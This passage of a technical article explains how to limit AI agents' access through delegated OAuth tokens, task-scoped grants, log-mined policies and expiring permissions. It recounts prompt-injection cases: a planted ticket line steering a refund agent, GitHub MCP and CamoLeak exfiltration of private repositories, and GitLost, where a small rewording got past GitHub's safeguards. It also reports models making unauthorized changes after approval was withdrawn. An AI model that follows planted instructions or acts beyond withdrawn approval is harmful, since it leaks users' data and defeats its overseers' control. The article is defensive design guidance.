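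1. Dana logs in and receives a token that identifies her and has the support agent as its audience.
2. The agent's software sends the authorization server, which issues tokens, Dana's token as the "subject token" and the agent's own as the "actor token".
3. In the same request, it asks for the payment service as the audience and refunds as the scope.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Dana's token can include a field called "may_act" that lists the agent as an authorized actor.
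5. The server returns a new token with Dana as its subject. A field called "act" identifies the agent as the current actor.
6. The agent's software attaches the new token to the refund request.

The software must send Dana's token, but it can leave out the actor token, the audience and the scope.

A careless token request can grant more access than the task needs. If the software asks for several scopes at several services in one exchange, the new token covers every combination. For example, if an agent needs to read orders and write ticket entries but requests "read" and "write" for both services together, it can also write to orders. Two separate exchanges, one to read orders and one to write ticket entries, avoid this.

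The new token also has no lasting connection to the old one, so cancelling Dana's login would not normally cancel the new token. In Jones and colleagues' examples, the new tokens last between one minute and one hour.

### Three tokens for the same refund

The payment service could receive any of three tokens with Dana's refund, shown here in simplified form. The agent might use its own service account:

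```
{
  "sub":   "support-agent",
  "aud":   "payments",
  "scope": "refund",
  "exp":   "11:00"
}
```

It might use a token that shows only Dana:

```
{
  "sub":   "dana",
  "aud":   "payments",
  "scope": "refund",
  "exp":   "11:00"
}
```

Or it might use a delegated token that shows both:

```
{
  "sub":   "dana",
  "act":   { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud":   "payments",
  "scope": "refund",
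  "exp":   "11:00"
}
```

When a token identifies only Dana, Jones and colleagues call its use impersonation, because the payment service cannot distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can tell that it is acting for Dana. If the agent's software submits Dana's token without an actor token, it can get only an impersonation token. Even if it submits both, the authorization server determines whether the new token includes both identities, so developers should check that token for the "act" field.

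The authorization server can restrict an impersonation token to a narrow scope, a short period or a single use. But the payment service would log only that Dana made the refund, and it couldn't apply a separate limit to the agent.

### How Microsoft's flow works for agents

In an on-behalf-of flow, a service obtains a token to act for a user at another service. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes a version for agents that adds an "agent identity blueprint", a template from which a company creates agent identities. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has no credentials of its own, so the blueprint has to obtain tokens for it.

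| Token | Who obtains it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tc | the application where Dana logs in | Dana has logged in, and the token is for this blueprint |
| T1 | the blueprint, using its own credential | the blueprint vouches for this agent identity |
| Resource token | the agent identity, by submitting Tc and T1 | the agent may act for Dana at the payment service |

Before issuing the resource token, Microsoft's identity service checks that Tc is for the blueprint, that T1 belongs to the same blueprint, and that T1 refers to the agent making the request. A token Dana obtained for a different service, such as her email, would fail the first check. Microsoft considers implementing the protocol by hand error-prone and recommends its own libraries.

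The result is a delegated token, although its fields have different names. Microsoft puts the user's identifier in "oid" and the agent's in "azp" or "appid", depending on the token version. Another field contains the number 11 if the actor is an agent.

Agents cannot open a consent screen, so an administrator approves permissions for the blueprint from which they are created, and the agents can inherit them. This saves a lot of work but broadens the agents' permissions. If the shop created a refund agent and an agent for stock questions from one blueprint, both could inherit the right to make refunds.

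The flow also supports background work. After Dana has gone home, an agent can use a refresh token to obtain new access tokens without her logging in again. Dana's identifier in a token therefore shows that she logged in at some point and that the company lets the agent act for her, but not that she asked for the refund the agent is about to make.

### Which attacks the intersection stops

Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines the effective permissions of an application acting for a user as the intersection of what the application may do and what the user may do. In Microsoft's example, an application with permission to read all files acts for a user named Tom and can read only the files that Tom can read. But if Tom has access to 10,000 files and asks for a summary of one, the application can still read the other 9,999.

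To prevent that, the system has to include the task in the intersection, as Silverlock's design does. Let U be the user's permissions, A the agent's and T the task's. The effective permission is then

E = U ∩ A ∩ T.

For Dana's refund, U and A each allow up to 500 euros on any order, while T allows up to 40 euros on order 8812.

Two attacks show what each part contributes. In one, Sam from the warehouse, who can read orders but not refund them, asks the shared support agent to refund 40 euros on order 8812. In the other, Dana makes her usual request, but the line in ticket 311 misleads the agent into requesting a refund of 480 euros on order 9400.

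| What the payment service checks | Sam asks for €40 on order 8812 | Planted line asks for €480 on order 9400 |
|---|---|---|
| the agent | allowed | allowed |
| the user | refused | allowed |
| the user and the agent | refused | allowed |
| the agent and the task | allowed | refused |
| the user, the agent and the task | refused | refused |

When the agent uses its own service account, the payment service receives no information about Sam, so his request succeeds. This is the classic confused deputy problem, and either token that identifies the user prevents it. Neither token prevents the refund on order 9400, because Dana could approve that refund herself, but a limit that specifies order 8812 does.

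The fourth row shows that a task limit cannot replace the check on the user. If the grant service accepted Sam's request and created a task for order 8812, the refund sent to the payment service would match its task exactly.

The amounts at stake differ as much as the outcomes. The example shop again has 1,000 refundable orders of at least 500 euros each, and each person asks for a 40-euro refund on order 8812. The table shows the most a misled agent could pay out with one refund per order.

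| Who asks | Agent's permissions only | User and agent | User, agent and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | €500,000 | €0 | €0 |
| a trainee with a €30 limit | €500,000 | €30,000 | €30 |
| Dana | €500,000 | €500,000 | €40 |

Dana and the agent have the same role, so adding her identity to the token does not reduce the possible loss. Intersecting the two sets of permissions helps most when an agent's users have much less access than the agent does. This is true of many shared agents, so the check is worth having.

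Impersonation and delegation gave the same results in both attacks, but they differ when the user has more access than the agent should. Suppose a finance manager who can refund up to 5,000 euros uses the support agent, and the agent follows a planted instruction to refund 2,000. If the token identifies only the manager, the payment service would allow the refund. A delegated token also identifies the agent, so the service could apply the agent's 500-euro limit and refuse.

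A delegated token provides the two identities, but the payment service still has to combine their permissions correctly. Jones and colleagues specify which identities a service may consider, but they don't require it to check that both have permission. A service that accepted the token and then checked only the agent's role would give Sam his refund.

Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorization decision has to use two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from. The chain from Dana to the support agent belongs in the first, and the customer's line in ticket 311 belongs in the second. A delegated token contains only the chain of authority, so it is not enough for the decision.

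### Three cases at GitHub

Researchers have shown how agents can misuse borrowed access on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Only selected people can read a private repository, but outsiders can often post an "issue", such as a bug report, in a public one.

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found in May 2025 against agents connected to GitHub through the company's official MCP server. The attacker posts an issue with hidden instructions in a user's public repository. The attack takes effect only when the user asks the agent to look through open issues, according to BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data*. The agent can then read the user's private repositories and publish what it finds in a pull request, a proposed change to the public code.

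The agent used the user's own permissions, so checking them would not have stopped it. A credential limited to the public repository would have kept the agent out of the private ones.

The same thing happened with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, through a flaw called CamoLeak that Omer Mayraz disclosed on October 8, 2025. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) explains that the assistant works with the permissions of whoever asks it a question. When a developer asked about a pull request containing hidden instructions, the assistant followed them, searched the developer's private repositories and sent data out through GitHub's image service.

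GitHub responded by disabling image rendering in the chat, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*. This closed the route the data had taken but did not reduce what the assistant could read, so another flaw that let data out could expose the same repositories.

In July 2026 the security company Noma reported a different kind of case, which it named GitLost. GitHub's Agentic Workflows run an AI agent in response to events in a repository. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), Noma tested a workflow that read newly assigned issues, replied in public comments and had read access to the organization's other repositories. An issue filed by an outsider led the agent to post the README, an introductory file, from a private repository. A small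 change in wording got past the GitHub safeguards meant to prevent this.

Here the outsider borrowed the workflow's access, much as Sam borrowed the support agent's. The outsider could not read the private repository, so a check on the outsider's permissions would have prevented the leak. But the system has to check the right person. An automated rule had assigned the issue, so no user had asked the agent for anything. If an employee had assigned it and the agent had used that employee's access, the check could have passed. Dana's shop has the same problem, because the customer writes part of ticket 311 but Dana starts the task.

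An organization can prevent this particular leak by withholding credentials for other private repositories from any workflow that answers the public. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* explains that a workflow needs explicit authentication to read those repositories. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports the researchers' view that the flaw cannot be fixed in code, which may be true of the model's tendency to follow planted instructions. But Noma itself recommended giving agents minimal permissions and restricting what they can post publicly, and GitHub likewise advises limiting tokens to the repositories a workflow needs.

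### Following authority through several agents

Suppose the support agent passes Dana's refund to a second agent that handles all the shop's payments. The payments agent can exchange the token it receives for a new one, or it can log in to the payment service as itself.

| Step | Subject of the token | Current actor | Earlier actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana contacts the support agent | Dana | none | none |
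| The support agent exchanges Dana's token and contacts the payments agent | Dana | support agent | none |
| The payments agent exchanges that token | Dana | payments agent | support agent |
| Or the payments agent logs in as itself | payments agent | none | none |

If the payments agent logs in as itself, the request no longer identifies Dana. The payment service can then check only the agent's permissions, so Sam's request would succeed unless an earlier agent had refused it. One such login is enough to undo the check on the user's permissions, even if every other agent in the chain uses delegated tokens.

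A token can also appear to represent a person when no person is present. Microsoft lets an agent have its own user account and obtain a token as that user. The token's type is "user", as it would be for a human employee, but the identifier belongs to the agent's account, and another field contains the number 13 to mark the user as an agent. A payment service that checked only the type could mistake the agent for an employee.

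When the payments agent exchanges the token, Dana remains the subject and the support agent appears as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues record this history by nesting one "act" field inside another. They specify that a service deciding on access must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, and that earlier actors are "informational only".

This rule can widen access. Suppose the shop limits the support agent to refunds of 100 euros but lets the payments agent refund up to 500. The support agent asks for 300 euros on Dana's behalf. The payment service sees that Dana and the payments agent may both refund 300 euros, and it may not use the support agent's limit to refuse. For a chain of n agents, the safe result would be

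E = U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ∩ T,

but the service can apply only U, Aₙ and whatever limits the token's main fields contain. The authorization server therefore has to put the 100-euro limit in those fields when the support agent makes its exchange, and keep it there in later exchanges. Jones and colleagues suggest using the scope to restrict delegated rights, but their standard does not require each new token to be at least as narrow as the previous one.

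The rule has a practical advantage because a payment service doesn't need to know the permissions of every agent that handled a request before it arrived, or rely on a history that it may be unable to verify. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard lacks shared rules for preserving and validating the chain of agents over several exchanges. They propose six formats, which differ partly in how much of the chain a recipient can see.

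*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record users and agents in different types of token. In its example, Alice asks an agent to book a business trip, and the request passes from her employer to a booking company and then to that company's internal booking tool. Alice remains the subject throughout, while the current actor changes from the agent to the tool. Both proposals are drafts by individuals, not adopted standards. They would make it easier to keep Alice in the record, but even a complete record would not limit the agent to booking the trip she wanted.

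### Tokens for a single transaction

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) comes closer to limiting access to a single task. It proposes a short-lived token that contains the user's identity and the details of one operation. When a request enters a company's systems, a service at the edge exchanges the incoming access token for a transaction token. Every internal service that handles the request then receives this token unchanged.

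In their example, the token authorizes the purchase of 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes. For the refund, its main contents might be:

```
{
  "sub":    "dana",
  "aud":    "shop-internal",
  "req_wl": "grant-service",
  "scope":  "refund",
  "txn":    "t1",
  "tctx": {
    "action":      "refund",
    "order":       "8812",
    "amountCents": 4000
  },
  "exp":    "10:06"
}
```

The "tctx" field contains details that must not change as the request moves between services. The "req_wl" field identifies the program that requested the token. If the payment service takes the order and amount from "tctx", the payments agent cannot turn this refund into one for order 9400.

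Unlike Jones and colleagues, Tulshibagwale and colleagues require the service that issues tokens to ensure that the requested scope is no wider than that of the original token. The service must refuse the request if it cannot determine the original scope. It can replace a transaction token with a narrower one but never a broader one, so agents further along the chain cannot gain permissions by asking for a new token.

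The "txn" field gives the transaction a unique identifier. By default, someone who copied the token could reuse it until it expired. If the payment service records each identifier, it can refuse a second 40-euro refund under t1. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when several copies of a service run without sharing their records.

The draft is not yet a standard. The IETF (2026), which publishes OAuth standards, set April 10 as the end of the working group's last call for comments. By August the group had reached consensus and was waiting for the accompanying write-up. It planned to send the draft for final review in December. An extension for agents is further behind. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) is an individual draft from May. An earlier version uses the "act" field to identify the agent, which the basic draft does not require.

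A transaction token works only within one company's systems. For requests that leave those systems, such as one from the shop to an outside payment provider, Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend a separate draft (version 17 as of July 2026) for passing identity and authorization between domains. The identity assertion grant is a related proposal in which a company's login service confirms an employee's identity to an outside application. The payment provider could use it to learn that the request concerns Dana, but would still need the refund details from another source.

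Programs can also start transactions without an incoming request, for example on a schedule. Such a program can ask for a token on a user's behalf by submitting the user's identifier in an unsigned message. The issuing service has to verify the program's identity and decide whether to allow the request. If the service approved such requests from the support agent's software too readily, the software could obtain a token with Dana as its subject when she hadn't asked for anything.

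Even with Dana's identity established, it matters when the token is created, as it did for AgentCap's tokens. In the draft's usual arrangement, an edge service takes the token's details from the incoming call. If the line in ticket 311 had already misled the agent, the token would specify order 9400 and 480 euros, and each internal service would process the customer's refund. The grant service therefore has to create the token from Dana's instruction before the agent opens the ticket, and the payment service has to refuse refunds without one.

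## Whether past activity shows what access is needed

The grant service can take the order and the amount for Dana's refund from her instruction, but someone still has to decide what the support role and the refund template should allow. Describing every job by hand takes time, so several methods start from the logs instead and treat a permission as unnecessary if an account hasn't used it for months.

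### From a log to a policy

Suppose the support agent runs under Dana's account and can therefore adjust stock. In three months it makes thousands of refunds and never touches stock. A program can turn the agent's log into a narrower policy in four steps:

1. It collects the agent's requests over a fixed period.
2. It works out which permission each request used.
3. It generalizes over resources, because next month's refunds will concern different orders.
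4. It leaves out every permission that no request used, such as adjusting stock.

According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, IAM Access Analyzer drafts a policy from up to 90 days of an account's history in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests. The draft lists individual actions for some services, but for others it shows only that the account used the service, and an administrator has to add the actions. The administrator also has to replace placeholders with the names of resources. Any older, broader policy stays in force until someone removes it.

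The draft leaves out some activity. The tool doesn't identify "data events", such as reading a stored file, so the draft for an agent that spent all day reading customer files might not list that action. CloudTrail also doesn't track PassRole, the permission to assign a role to an AWS service, so the administrator has to know that the program needs it.

AWS recommends the shortest possible period so that the tool finishes sooner. Its tutorial, *Generating a policy based on access activity*, selects the last seven days. A week may be enough for a program that does the same work every day, but it would miss end-of-month activity.

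Generalizing over resources is the hardest of the four steps. A log gives "only a lower bound on the entitlements" (*Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, 2014), so a useful policy has to allow some requests that nobody has made yet. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool developed at AWS that automates this step. In its example, an instructor gives teaching assistants broad access to a class's files and then holds a practice session. The log shows the assistants reading files in two folders under "fall" and uploading files only to "fall/grade". The tool therefore limits reading to "fall/\*" and uploading to "fall/grade/\*". A policy that listed only the exact files in the log would have been narrower, but it would have blocked access to the next student's homework.

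If R is the set of logged requests, P the original policy and A(P) the set of requests it allows, the tool looks for a new policy P′ such that

R ⊆ A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The tool chooses the least permissive policy that keeps the original policy's structure. In tests on AWS accounts, the new policies allowed up to 99% fewer actions and still accepted every request in a set that the tool hadn't seen.

A shared beginning is a sensible guess for folders but a poor one for order numbers. Suppose the support agent's log contains refunds on orders 8790, 8812 and 8847. The possible rules would treat other orders as follows:

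| Rule for refunds | Order 8812 | Order 8813 | Order 9400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the three logged orders | allowed | refused | refused |
| orders beginning with 8 | allowed | allowed | refused |
| any order | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The second rule would happen to stop the planted request for order 9400, but it would also refuse that customer a legitimate refund. Only the third rule lets the desk do its work, and it covers the same orders as the support role.

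### Sixteen months of cloud logs

*Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) defines the problem as a balance between over-privilege and under-privilege, its terms for over-grants and under-grants. It compares three algorithms on 5.2 million AWS log entries. The simplest builds roles from the permissions people have used. The other two use machine learning, and a patent application, *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (Sanders and Yue, 2020), describes methods of both kinds. One groups users who behave alike and gives everyone in the group every permission that any member has used. If one of the desk's 50 employees had exported the customer list, everyone in that employee's group could export it. The other trains a classifier on past activity to predict each user's permissions.

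Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, then tried attribute-based rules. They used 4.7 million log entries from a software company, covering 38 people over 16 months from March 2017. All 38 people worked under a policy that allowed everything.

The algorithm treats each log entry as a set of attributes, such as the user, the action, the type of resource and the country or US state of the request. It finds combinations of attributes that occur often and turns each into a candidate rule. A candidate scores well if it covers many entries and allows few combinations that nobody used. The algorithm adds the best candidate to the policy, sets aside the entries that rule covers, and repeats until the policy covers every entry.

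To test a policy, Sanders and Yue derived it from one stretch of the log, the observation period, and applied it to the stretch that followed. Let a be the number of later requests that the policy allows and b the number it refuses. Let c be the number of unused combinations that it allows and d the number it refuses. Their two measures are

TPR = a ÷ (a + b) and FPR = c ÷ (c + d).

An ideal policy has a TPR of 1, meaning no under-grants, and an FPR of 0, meaning no over-grants. Plotting the two rates across the algorithm's settings gives a curve that shows the trade-off between them. The area under the curve summarizes performance, and a perfect score is 1.

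| Observation period | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9963 |
| 15 days | 0.9985 |
| 30 days | 0.9993 |
| 45 days | 0.9991 |
| 60 days | 0.9987 |

A longer period tends to reduce under-grants and increase over-grants, because the algorithm has more past activity to permit. Both effects were small here, and the score peaked at 30 days. In a separate comparison, the attribute rules scored 0.9973, while the simple role-based method scored 0.9269 over periods of 3 to 120 days. With 30 days of data, the attribute rules allowed more of the needed requests than the roles did with 120 days.

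These scores make the policies look more restrictive than they would be in practice. The main tests had 510 million valid combinations of attributes, so even a small FPR can allow a lot of access. At an FPR of 5%, the strictest result in one series of tests, a policy would allow about 25 million combinations that nobody used.

The TPR has the opposite weakness because it counts requests, not kinds of work. If each of Dana's 40 daily tickets takes four requests, she makes 40,000 requests in a year of 250 working days, plus one export for the mailing. A policy that refused the export would still have a TPR of about 0.99998 for the year, even though it blocked the mailing.

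### The yearly mailing and the single attack

The company's average active user performed 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, compared with 168 over all 16 months. The groups being averaged differ somewhat because people joined and left, but a month of records clearly contained well under half of the different actions people eventually performed.

With a 90-day limit, a log read on a random date would include Dana's yearly export about one time in four. A one-year limit would always include the export, but a long enough limit would also include the warehouse work she gave up two years ago. No single period suits both kinds of work. A company can reduce the problem by making removed permissions available on request, as Google suggests. If Dana's export permission were wrongly removed, she would then only have a short wait once a year.

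A log also records things that should never have happened. Suppose a line planted in a ticket once led the support agent to export the customer list. The log would contain one export by the agent and one by Dana. A program that builds a policy from everything in the log would permit the agent's export. If the program dropped rare events, it would remove Dana's export as well.

D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, and argue that this is reasonable because companies often run applications in a trial mode before opening them to users. A trial like this works for a class with practice files. It is harder to train a support agent this way, because a trial with invented customers would miss the odd requests that real customers make, and requests from real customers may contain planted instructions.

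Sanders and Yue's measures would not reveal the problem. They count any later request that the policy allows as a correct prediction, so if the attacker attempted a second export, a policy that allowed it would score higher than one that refused it. Access Analyzer adds a further risk because it also reviews denied actions, so an attempt that the old policy blocked could appear in the draft of the new one, and the administrator would have to recognize it.

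### Finding roles in a table of permissions

Role mining derives roles from the permissions people already have. In the shop, for example, Dana has support and warehouse permissions and the right to export. Ben is the colleague whose account an administrator copied from hers. Lea has only ever worked in support, and Sam works in the warehouse.

| Granted | Read orders | Refund | Edit tickets | Adjust stock | Export customers |
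|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Call this matrix G. Role mining splits it into a matrix A, which assigns users to roles, and a matrix B, which assigns permissions to roles, so that

G(u, p) = 1 ⇔ there is a role r with A(u, r) = 1 and B(r, p) = 1.

In other words, a user has a permission exactly when at least one of the user's roles includes it. One solution has three roles:

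| Matrix A | Support | Warehouse | Mailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lea | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 1 | 0 |

| Matrix B | Read orders | Refund | Edit tickets | Adjust stock | Export customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mailing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two roles can't reproduce this matrix, because Lea and Sam each need a role that contains nothing beyond their own permissions, and neither role could include the export. Finding the smallest number of roles for a large company is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Practical tools therefore use approximations.

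Minimizing the number of roles doesn't determine which roles to use. The shop could replace the mailing role with one called "everything", give it to Dana and Ben, and still have three roles and the same permissions. Both solutions let Ben adjust stock and export customers, though he has never done either. Since the method has to reproduce G, it keeps the access Ben got from the administrator's careless copy, whether or not his job requires it. The next person given the "everything" role would get the same access. Sanders and Yue criticize role mining because it starts from existing assignments and judges the resulting roles by how easy they are to maintain.

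Starting from permissions used in the past 90 days gives a different matrix, assuming the mailing didn't fall in that period:

| Used | Read orders | Refund | Edit tickets | Adjust stock | Export customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Now two roles are enough, support and warehouse. The change removes four permissions, and three of them were unnecessary. The fourth is Dana's export.

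### Starting from written requirements

The shop must decide whether Dana should be able to export the list, and logs don't contain that decision. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCedar, a system that starts from such decisions. A language model writes a Cedar policy from requirements in plain English, and a solver checks the result.

Suppose the shop's requirements say that support staff may refund up to 500 euros, that nobody may refund an order under fraud review, and that the system should refuse everything else. AutoCedar first has the model translate each requirement into a small condition. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects the conditions one at a time. From the approved conditions, ordinary code calculates a "floor", the requests that the final policy must allow, and a "ceiling", which marks the most it may allow. If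 L is the floor, U the ceiling and P the policy, then P has to satisfy

L ⊆ A(P) ⊆ U.

The model then writes a full policy. If the policy omits the fraud rule, the solver returns a counterexample, such as Dana refunding an order under review. AutoCedar passes this request back to the model and tells it to tighten the policy. If the policy refused a refund inside the floor, AutoCedar would tell the model to loosen it. The floor and ceiling stay fixed, so the model can't pass the check by changing them.

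Vatsa and colleagues tested this loop on CedarBench, their collection of 221 tasks. Two commercial models reached a passing policy on every task, after averages of 1.67 and 2.51 attempts. On a subset of 100 tasks, a model given only the vocabulary and the written description passed 85. It passed 94 with the solver's plain output and all 100 with AutoCedar's directions for repair. But each CedarBench task comes with a finished target, so the tests measured how well the system meets a target and didn't check whether the target was right.

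Another test started from plain-English requirements for which the researchers already had a correct policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies passed every check but were wrong because the target they were checked against was wrong. In 17 of those cases, the floor (the requests a policy must allow) included requests that the correct policy refuses, so the solver certified a policy that allowed too much.

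That is a clear improvement, and the remaining errors now fall at the step where a reviewer approves the small conditions and has some chance of noticing them. Real requirements may be harder, because a language model wrote the test texts from exact specifications. In a separate study, 14 participants preferred AutoCedar's policies to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 judgements, but the study did not test how well people approve the conditions.

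The method suits the shop's lasting rules, but it misses requirements that nobody wrote down. A log can help find those. If the log shows requests that employees make every week and the finished policy would deny, someone probably forgot to mention that work.

### When the log belongs to an agent

Sanders and Yue left requests made by programs out of their study. Those requests were "very consistent", so anyone could derive a tight policy directly from the log. That was true of the programs in their data from 2017 and 2018. An agent may choose different calls each time it does the same task. Three runs of Dana's refund might use these permissions:

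| Permission | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order by its number | used | used | used |
| Search all orders by customer name | | used | |
| Read customer details | | | used |
| Refund an order | used | used | used |
| Read a ticket and add an entry | used | used | used |

A policy based on the first run would block the search in the second. A policy based on all three would let the agent search every order and read customer details, though the first run shows that the refund requires neither. The log records the steps the model happened to take, and a new version of the model may take different ones.

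More data helps with part of this. If a call appears in a share p of runs, the chance that n runs don't include it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A call that appears in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100 runs and a 5% chance of not appearing in the first 300. At 2,000 tickets a day, the desk would record such calls almost immediately. But collecting more runs also adds to the policy every unnecessary call the agent makes during them.

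When a call is refused, an agent may find another way to finish the task. The shop could therefore replay the refund in a test system, removing one permission at a time, and keep only the permissions the agent can't finish without. This would measure need more directly than a log does, but it would take many extra runs. The tests would also have to include unusual refunds, or the shop would remove permissions that only those refunds require.

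### What history can add to a task's grant

With enough review, the support agent's log could justify removing its stock and export permissions. The smaller role would still allow a refund on any order, and Noyan's tests suggest that limiting permissions only by role achieves less than half of the possible reduction.

A log could help with the refund template if the shop recorded the task's terms next to each call. After a thousand refunds, a program might detect that the refunded order always matches the order in the task record, which is the main condition of the Cedar rule for Dana's refund. The algorithm that Sanders and Yue tested in 2019 could not produce this condition, because its rules compare attributes only with fixed values, such as a particular region, and not with each other. A person could write the condition in one line and then use the log to check how many past refunds it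 would have refused.

Past activity can therefore help set the most access the role can have and the form of the grant, but it can't supply the order number or the amount, because no earlier refund shows that Dana wants to return 40 euros on order 8812.

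## Whether shorter or narrower grants contain a misled agent

A company can reduce an agent's access by ending its permissions sooner or by making them cover less. Both changes lower the same simple measure:

exposure = permissions × hours.

Suppose an agent has 40 permissions and carries out 30 tasks in a 720-hour month. Forty permissions is realistic, since Parkinson and colleagues report that an older type of GitHub token with the broad "repo" scope lets an agent use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access.

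If an agent holds 40 standing permissions for a 30-day month, the exposure is 40 × 720 = 28,800 permission-hours. If it performs 30 tasks that month and activates all 40 permissions for one hour per task, the exposure falls to 40 × 1 × 30 = 1,200 permission-hours. If each task gets only three permissions for six minutes, the exposure is 3 × 0.1 × 30 = 9 permission-hours.

| Arrangement | Permission-hours per month | Average number active at a random moment | Number a misled agent holds during a task |
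|---|---|---|---|
| 40 standing permissions | 28,800 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 permissions, one hour per task | 1,200 | 1.67 | 40 |
| 3 permissions, six minutes per task | 9 | 0.0125 | 3 |

The third column is the relevant measure of risk from a thief who tries the agent's credentials at a random time. Activating the permissions for an hour per task cuts that risk by a factor of 24. But planted text misleads an agent while it is working, when all 40 permissions are active, so the fourth column matters more for prompt injection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the quantity in the fourth column the "blast radius", meaning everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before the system has to make a new authorization decision.

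The third arrangement is both shorter and narrower. If the agent kept its three permissions for an hour per task, the exposure would be 90 permission-hours instead of 9, but a misled agent would still hold only three permissions.

As on the busy refund desk, the time limit does not reduce exposure when the agent works without pause. An agent doing one-hour tasks back to back would perform 720 a month, and activating 40 permissions for each would bring the exposure back to 28,800 permission-hours. Activating three permissions per task would reduce it to 2,160.

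Like Noyan's measure, this one misses the difference between permission to refund any order and permission to refund order 8812.

### What ending a permission achieves

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) isolates the effect of a time limit by giving two coding agents the same permissions and taking them away from only one. Its system, PORTICO, starts each task with a small set of permissions and lets the agent request others that the task's written rules allow. An extra permission ends when something outside the model confirms that the work is finished, for example when the tests pass; the agent's own claim doesn't count. The comparison system granted the same permissions at the same steps but never removed them.

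In ten runs with each system, the agents completed every task, and the two systems made the same decisions while the extra permission was open. When the agents tried to read the extra file again after the work that required it had ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed all ten.

Santos-Grueiro also tested harmful actions. In six cases, the model used a temporary permission properly and then received a planted instruction to use it again. The cases covered changing files, altering version-control data and sending data over a network. PORTICO blocked the second use every time, while the comparison system allowed it every time. These small tests of the mechanism confirm that a time limit blocks actions prompted by instructions that arrive after the permission has ended, but they don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

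Ending permissions early can also keep agents from finishing their tasks. In another 42 combinations of tasks and models, agents completed 31 under PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some permissions ended before the agent had finished using them, and the agent either couldn't get them back or didn't request them again.

Published security flaws offer another way to compare shorter grants with narrower ones. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 patched flaws in three agent products where an approval failed to limit what the agent did. In five, something changed between approval and execution. For example, a user approved a script, and someone rewrote it before it ran. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did more than the approval covered. For example, one product let a user approve an exact command and then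 ran the same program with different arguments.

A shorter delay would have left less time for the changes in the first five cases, but it would not have helped in the other 12. The sample contains only flaws that fitted the study's selection rules, so the ratio of 12 to five is weak evidence of how common each kind is. Still, the 12 cases show that products can get the breadth of an approval wrong even when its timing is correct.

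### When someone withdraws an approval halfway through

A time limit works only if the service checks it when the action takes effect. In the same study, Santos-Grueiro told five models they could make a change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. The system withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts partway through the task.

| Model | Unauthorized changes with no notice | Unauthorized changes after a notice |
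|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider refused some requests. The middle column includes cases where the models couldn't have known about the change, so it doesn't measure only disobedience, but it does show why a company can't rely on the agent to stop. No unauthorized change went through when the service checked the approval as part of making the change, though the design guaranteed this because the service and the scoring used the same rule.

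Agents sometimes kept working after a refusal. In a separate coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish finished code after losing permission to publish it to the live system. In 11 of 12 runs, they published it to a test system instead, which their instructions allowed.

### The same request under four kinds of authorization

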